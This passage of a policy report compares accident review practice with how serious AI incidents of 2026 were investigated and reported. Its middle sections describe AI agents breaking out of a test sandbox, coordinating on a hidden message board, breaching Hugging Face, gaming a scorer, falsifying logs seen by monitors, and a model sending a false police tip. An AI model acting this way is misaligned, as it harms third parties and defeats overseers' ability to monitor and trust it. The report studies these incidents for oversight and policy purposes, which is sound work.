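House committee leaders had a rival bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, which they said was meant to address all 50 recommendations. In a letter of 26 February, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) of the NTSB told the committees that the bill as introduced would address only "a few" of them and that they could not support it, mainly because it lacked the ADS-B In requirement. The board also published a comparison of the bill with its recommendations, so anyone could check the sponsors' claim line by line.

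The committees met the NTSB over the following weeks and revised the text. At the end of March the NTSB announced that the new version would require the two departments and the FAA to take actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". The House passed the revised bill by 396 votes to 10 on 14 April.

The revised bill restored the ADS-B In requirement but did not match the board's recommendations exactly. The NTSB had asked for the equipment on all military aircraft in the national airspace. The bill gave the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention technology and exempted fighters, bombers, drones and other special-mission aircraft, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. It also let private pilots use portable ADS-B units (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026).

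The victims' families thought the House bill was still too weak. They argued that the technology it relied on was not ready to install, so operators would ask for waivers and Congress would be pressed to delay the deadline. Cruz and Cantwell had objected in March that the bill did not clearly require ADS-B. The families' view differed from the NTSB's partly because the board had described what would follow if the agencies completed every action, while the families doubted that the agencies would finish on time.

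Negotiations between the two chambers then took months. In July the NTSB pressed Congress to reconcile the bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). In October the army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, 2026).

On 17 November Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reports that the agreement had no bill text and that Cantwell said there was no deal on the military provisions. Those provisions were still unfinished when the army, under pressure from lawmakers and the NTSB, postponed resuming its training flights near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights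 Near DCA*. Neither bill had become law by then, and both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts a compromise first.

The two bills show how a recommendation can become law and how it may change along the way. The board could say publicly and in detail that a bill omitted ADS-B In, which made the requirement hard to leave out. It had much less influence over the military exemptions, where a powerful department objected to the cost. The FAA can also act without waiting for Congress, as it did on the helicopter route.

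### How often do recipients carry recommendations out?

The NTSB reports that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a higher ratio. Organisations therefore often do what the board asks, even though it has no enforcement powers. But these figures exclude recommendations that are still open, including those that the recipient has refused to adopt and the board will not drop.

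The 2025 figures for federal transport regulators show how much this matters.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
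| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

Counting only closed recommendations, the highway safety agency has a perfect record for 2025, but it also had 62 unresolved disagreements with the board. The 197 open cases built up over many years and the closures come from a single year, so dividing one by the other would not give a fair failure rate. A better approach would be to take all the recommendations issued in a given year and check their status five and ten years later.

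The percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, so a small request that was carried out counts as much as a large one. In 2024 the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, and the regulator did so in March 2025. Positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain collisions and derailments, was a much larger request. The NTSB first called for automatic train control of this kind in 1970, Congress made it compulsory on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020.

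Cases like these make it hard to say how long recommendations typically stay open. The FAA acted on an urgent recommendation about the Washington helicopter route in three days, while positive train control took 50 years. An average based on closed cases would be too short, because it would leave out the longest-running disputes, which have no closing date.

Researchers have less data on responses to coroners' reports. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 reports from England and Wales that involved medicines. Of the 1,245 responses expected from the organisations that received these reports, 630 (51%) were missing from the judiciary's website. Some replies may have been sent but not published, so the true rate of non-response is probably lower. But an unpublished reply is of little use to another hospital with the same problem, and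 even a published one shows only what the recipient promised to do.

### What other industries do with incident reports

Boards investigate only a small share of incidents in depth. Most reports go to a regulator or another official body, and what happens next depends on the purpose of the reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It groups the actions a receiving body can take into four kinds: sharing the information within the industry, disclosing it to the public, auditing an organisation and taking regulatory action.

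Sharing and disclosure mainly help others learn, whereas audits and regulatory action can hold the organisation to account. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both well, because learning and accountability call for opposite designs. If a pilot's voluntary report can lead to a fine, the pilot has a reason not to write it. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including one for air traffic controllers and one for flight attendants.

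Several reporting channels can also reveal more about the same event. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that other sources had already submitted. For AI, a developer may hold the logs while a customer knows what the agent damaged, so a report from only one of them would be incomplete.

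Eight of the nine industries do not rely on independent databases alone. Wei and Heim argue that public AI incident databases lack support from industry and government, and describe AI incident investigation as immature. A new reporting law could therefore produce thousands of reports that nobody has the staff or methods to analyse. Their comparison describes how industries have designed their systems but does not test which design prevents the most accidents.

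### Do reviews make accidents rarer?

Flying on a US airline is far safer than it was when Congress created the NTSB in 1967. The board's investigations may have contributed, but better engines, flight simulators, stricter rules and improved weather forecasting also helped, so the fall in accidents alone doesn't show that the board made flying safer.

Individual remedies provide better evidence. After a jet flew into a hillside near Washington in 1974, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Crashes of that type became much less common. Researchers could test whether the device worked by comparing similar aircraft with and without it, counting only the accidents it was meant to prevent. This would not show whether the investigation was necessary, because engineers had already developed the device and some airlines might have bought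 it anyway.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) followed US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that those whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. The effect appeared mainly in specialist airlines. The paper argues that varied causes push a company to search more deeply instead of blaming the pilot. This supports the idea that companies learn from past failures, but the study is observational, and there are other possible reasons for fewer accidents. Airlines also face pressure from insurers, regulators and frightened customers after an accident, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

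*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that patients came to less harm. The effect on safety is hard to measure, partly because a rising number of reports may only mean better reporting, as it may with AI incidents.

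The most convincing causal studies concern inspections and publicity. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared companies that California's workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with similar companies it had not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected companies. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied a federal policy of issuing press releases about workplace safety penalties above a certain size. Publicity about one workplace led others nearby in the same industry to commit fewer violations.

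Johnson's result makes it plausible that a board's public report could influence companies it never investigated. However, the regulators in both studies could impose fines, while a review board can usually only make recommendations, so the results may not apply to review boards.

A board for AI incidents could gather better evidence of whether its reviews work. It would probably receive reports of many more near misses than it could investigate, so it could choose some at random for a full review. After a year or two, it could compare how often the same failure recurred in the reviewed and unreviewed groups. The comparison would be imperfect, since developers could apply the lessons of one review to all their systems, but it would separate cause from correlation better than a falling accident rate can.

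## How were the serious AI incidents of 2026 reviewed?

AI developers reviewed most of the serious incidents of 2026 themselves, because no board was responsible for reviewing them. OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by publishing a technical report and letting three outside researchers examine part of the evidence. This makes the case a good test of what voluntary review can achieve.

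### The breach and its discovery

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each of the tens of thousands of agents in the test to work alone and without internet access, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

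Between 11 and 13 July, agents used both credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials for other services, including Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

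Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said the company had informed law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents used. Its analysts had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial AI models they tried first refused to process the attack data, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

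OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. His timeline draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

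OpenAI's monitors missed the breach of Hugging Face. Separate activity triggered the alert six days after the breach had ended. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, as the army and the FAA did after the Washington collision, and the two companies made the connection only by comparing what they had.

OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident.

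### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it made the connection. Its staff investigated with outside lawyers and experts the company had hired to assist those lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. They could search the company's internal records and millions of past model runs, which no outsider could have done.

The report describes three warnings before the breach:

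- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

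The agents were inside Hugging Face four days after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI is milder, conceding that in hindsight some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

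In this account, OpenAI does not explain why the staff on call thought the June run could continue, or who approved the restart in July and on what evidence. An NTSB investigator would ask what information those people had, what authority they had to stop a test and what they stood to lose by pausing one. OpenAI says the report covers technical lessons and that the company is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

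The report covers technical causes in much more depth. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept looking for other ways. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

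Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating of this kind had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Only someone with the training records could have established this, which shows what a company's own review can contribute.

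### The outside review

OpenAI also asked for an assessment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their joint report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

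The parties agreed on 29 July that the investigators would answer seven questions about which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total.

The extra visits mattered because the evidence was incomplete at first. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI then supplied about 200 more, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. During the second visit, they picked random messages from the board and searched the collection for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents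 were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the last visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that the investigators could check. The final collection of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The investigators discovered only then that some agents had successfully altered records of their own actions. If the review had ended after two days, as planned, its readers would not have learned this.

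Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

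The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on OpenAI's own models to analyse them. This weakens the findings, because the main model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. It sometimes adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and one analysis left out a large amount of data before anyone noticed. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They checked samples by hand, and they think the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Cross-checking with a model from a different family, as the October practices recommend, would have reduced the risk.

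The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's own researchers had no access to it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented experiments under other conditions that might have shown how readily the behaviour would recur. A future review could allow supervised tests on an isolated copy.

### Where the reports disagree

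OpenAI said in a statement on 21 July that the agents had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In its August report, it also treated the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of its timeline, in which the company similarly calls the intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation, after an agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host reference solutions.

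Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the code that a successful attack was supposed to reveal. They did not simply submit it, because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the codes they already had would have passed.

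The remedy depends on the agents' motive. Hiding the answers better could reduce the temptation if the agents were after the answers, but it would do little if they were trying to understand the scorer. In that case, the developer would have to deal with the impossible tasks and the incentive to fool the scorer. The investigators' reading has better support because they traced the attack through a nearly complete collection of messages and reasoning. But they say only that this "seemed" to be the main motive, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same one.

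The investigators' and OpenAI's accounts of the logs also conflict. In at least 96 of the investigators' transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified actions so that the record showed one command while the computer did something else. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, but this isn't clear from either report.

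Someone needs to resolve the differences between the two reconstructions, because both depend on these records. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreement. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but they cannot rule it out. A review board could have asked OpenAI for the underlying records and reconciled the two accounts before publishing its findings.

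### Who decided what to investigate?

OpenAI limited the outside review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agreement also excluded:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
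- whether the safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned changes would be enough.

These exclusions left the decisions of 27 June and 7 July without independent review. Both dates were in the review period, but none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's safeguards. The outside report therefore describes the agents' actions in great detail but contains little about the people who could have stopped them.

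METR had already described a fuller investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs where possible and test whether the developer's planned changes addressed the causes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower investigations could provide basic facts sooner. The July agreement covered only a narrower investigation, which would have been a reasonable first stage if someone had been responsible for the rest.

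OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators' private version included over 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn whether the investigators objected.

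METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its staff knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They disclose that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB is in a much stronger position because it could restrict Boeing's access to information without putting the investigation at risk.

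A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation when its terms were so restrictive. The commenter wanted a neutral third party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and legislation to require this if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

There is also a good case for OpenAI's approach. The company had no obligation to let outsiders in, yet it let them read unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still running. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, and it supplied more data when the investigators showed that what they had was incomplete. Terms less favourable to the company might have led it to refuse a review altogether, and might still lead other companies to refuse, though this argument applies only while reviews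 are voluntary.

Both reports came out impressively fast, 46 days after the breach began. The NTSB took 41 days to issue its preliminary report on the Washington collision, and preliminary reports normally contain much less analysis than these two do.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April.

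Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Three incidents in that many runs would be a rate of about one in 47,000. AI incident statistics usually lack such a rate, but this one is hard to interpret without knowing what the runs were. We would learn more about this risk from a thousand cyber tests with internet access than from 100,000 simple exercises without it. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, period and types of test the review covered, or whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic had not released the logs that others would need to check the review.

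Two more Anthropic cases became public in October. A model had filed the 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department site, and another test had produced the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are harder for the recipient to recognise than a break-in. Hugging Face had security software that looked for intruders, but a police department has no obvious way to know that a tip came from an AI test. Probably only Anthropic's records could have revealed the connection.

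The Meta and Google cases arose in tests that a contractor, Irregular, ran, so the evidence is split between the contractor and the developer. A contractor can explain how it set up the test environment and what limits it placed on the agent, while the developer knows how it trained the model. If either reviews the incident alone, it may miss a cause on the other's side or have a reason to blame the other. A board could require records from both, but in a voluntary review, the contract between them may determine who sees what.

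### How long did discovery and disclosure take?

The figures in brackets show the number of days since each event began. Dashes stand for missing dates.

| Event | Began | Detected | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents first reach the internet without permission | 26 May | About 26 May (0) | – | 5 August (71) |
| OpenAI agents use another service's account to store files | 9 July | By 20 July (11) | – | 28 July (19) |
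| Hugging Face breach: Hugging Face's response | 11 July | By 13 July (2) | Not applicable | 16 July (5) |
| Hugging Face breach: OpenAI's response | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July (at least 91) |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | October (at least 75) |

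Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it told the company the same day and the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could have kept only its own part in it secret. Disclosure took longer in the cases where no victim had made the incident public first.

The delays also had different causes. Most of the delay over the false police tip came before Anthropic discovered what its model had done, so better monitoring would have saved the most time. In May, an OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised internet access almost at once, but the public only heard about it 71 days later. Faster detection would not have shortened that delay. The company would have needed a rule about which internal warnings to pass on, and to whom.

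### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI reports it has reduced its research systems' access to the internet and is moving high-risk agents into more isolated environments. It is also expanding a system that uses AI to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

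That last rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when responders saw suspicious activity and let the test continue. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that specifies who can stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Whether it works will depend on how people use it when a pause would delay an important model. New safety structures can lack the authority they need, as NASA's safety office did after the Challenger disaster.

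OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in commercial products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, already knowing what had happened. A stronger test would use incidents that the people who built the monitors had never seen.

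For now, OpenAI's own governance bodies oversee the changes. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders, advises management. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent. The agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover OpenAI's remedies, whereas an outside panel oversaw NASA's redesign of its booster joint.

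None of the investigators' seven questions was about what OpenAI should do differently, so the company received no outside safety recommendations. OpenAI wrote its own plan of action, which has no completion dates. It may well carry out the whole plan, but it could also drop an item without explaining why, because the outside review did not require OpenAI to respond or set up a follow-up report that would have to disclose the omission.

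## What must AI developers report now, and to whom?

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some serious incidents, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government began demanding reports in October 2026, but no federal statute backs the demand. The state and EU laws require developers to send information to an authority, but they don't require the authority to find out why the incident happened.

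The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Article 73 applies to systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and policing. The EU has postponed most of its rules for those systems to December 2027 or later, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

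| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Power to investigate | What reaches a legislature or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation | None in the act | Anonymised annual summary to the Legislature and Governor from 2027 |
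| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act | Annual report to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | State emergency agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act | Annual report to the General Assembly and governor from 2029; redacted audit reports |
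| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model | No routine report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Member states decide | National authorities can demand documents and inspect | No routine report |
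| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then regular updates and a final report | As for Article 55 | None of its own | As for Article 55 | No routine report |

### One definition in three states

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so all three states have the same narrow trigger. All three definitions predate the incidents of summer 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. That was five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

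The states differ more over when the deadline starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts its 72 hours when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test.

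Suppose engineers find clear evidence of an incident on a Monday, and the company's lawyers take two weeks to decide whether it qualifies. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the lawyers finished. In New York or Illinois, that argument would probably fail because the evidence was already strong enough on Monday. The belief test therefore limits this kind of delay, but it doesn't help when a company's monitoring misses the evidence.

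The report can be very short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of them requires the cause, the people affected or any corrective action. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to.

All three acts require every frontier developer to report, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would break the law by not reporting, but would owe no fine under these clauses. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

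Members of the public can also report incidents. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported the attack on its systems. But the state offices have to review only the reports that developers submit, and an outsider will often struggle to explain why an event meets a definition that depends on the developer's internal evidence.

State officials may learn about a problem below the threshold in two other ways. First, large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company that revised such an assessment after an incident would have to include the revision. Second, California and Illinois protect employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a breach of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

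New York and Illinois will require large developers to file ownership details. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. It must also name people who will answer officials' questions, so the state has someone to contact after an incident. Developers share the cost of administering both acts.

### What California's Legislature will receive

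From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the Legislature an anonymised summary of incidents every year, which brings the state close to a full review cycle in one respect. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The first summary may contain very little. If the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, the summary need not include the best-known AI incident of the year. The office will also find it hard to keep developers anonymous, since few companies train models of this size. Even "one developer reported an attack on another company's servers" could identify the developer, so the office may have to remove the details that lawmakers would find most useful.

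The office or the Attorney General may send lawmakers an individual report at any time, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. The exemption makes it easier for a company to be candid, but it also prevents journalists and other developers from checking a report against other evidence.

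California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so no agency is regularly required to consider whether the reporting threshold is too high. In New York and Illinois, the annual reports must include any recommended changes to the law, which could include changes to the threshold.

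### The EU Code's three reports

The EU Code comes closer to a full cycle in another respect, because it follows an incident from the first warning to its resolution. Commitment 9 requires an initial report, intermediate reports and a final report. Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, summarises the stages as follows:

1. The developer sends its initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the severity of the incident.
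2. It updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.
3. It sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution and keeps its records for at least five years.

The Code sets the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

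Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model took part in a serious cyberattack. The initial report is due by 6 March. If the developer sends it that day, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July, 130 days after the discovery. In California, the same developer would only need to send a few sentences by 16 March, with no updates or final report.

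The rules differ as much in what a report must contain as in when it is due. Developers that signed the Code must report the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties, the model's role, their corrective action and the root cause analysis. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give customers and other outsiders a way to report them. This partly addresses the incentive to avoid finding incidents, because a developer cannot comply by relying only on its own monitoring.

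But the developer writes all three reports, so it could describe a faulty test environment as the root cause and say little about the managers who approved the test. A regulator would need other evidence to notice the omission.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to seek such evidence since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that breaches its obligations, or gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request, risks a fine. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

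These powers go well beyond those in the three state laws, but the Commission may choose not to use them. A final report does not automatically lead to an evaluation, and nobody has to publish the report or send it to the European Parliament. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research institute, criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent external investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

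Companies can also share some of those lessons with each other. The Future of Life Institute describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how the companies use it in practice.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta still has to report serious incidents under Article 55 if its models meet the threshold, but it has not agreed to the Code's timetable. The Commission can take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

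China has had reporting duties since 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers of generative AI must remove unlawful content, correct the model and tell the authorities. These rules were designed to control information, so they might not cover an AI agent's attack on another company's servers.

### The Hugging Face attack under each text

According to GovAI, California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The difference is mostly due to how the rules are worded.

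| Text | Deciding words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: stolen weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | Not reportable: no known injury |
| State laws: catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Not reportable: the known harm was far smaller |
| State laws: loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | Not reportable: no known injury |
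| State laws: deception | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable, but California officials said the attack fell short |
| AI Act, Article 73 | "high-risk AI systems placed on the Union market" | Not reportable: a cyber test of this kind is not a high-risk use |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "serious incidents" | Uncertain: depends on the harm and on which model was involved |
| EU Code | "serious cybersecurity breach" | Probably reportable within five days |
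| October practices | "significant uninstructed actions" | A control incident, but with no duty to report |

The attack involved an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, both of which are listed in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. But the catastrophe clause requires harm from such a risk on the scale the definition sets, and the loss-of-control clause requires an injury. An agent could break into dozens of companies without meeting either requirement if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed under $1 billion.

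Only the deception clause is seriously open to dispute. Some agents falsified the record of their actions, which looks like a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" would probably not help OpenAI, because nobody designed ExploitGym to make agents falsify records.

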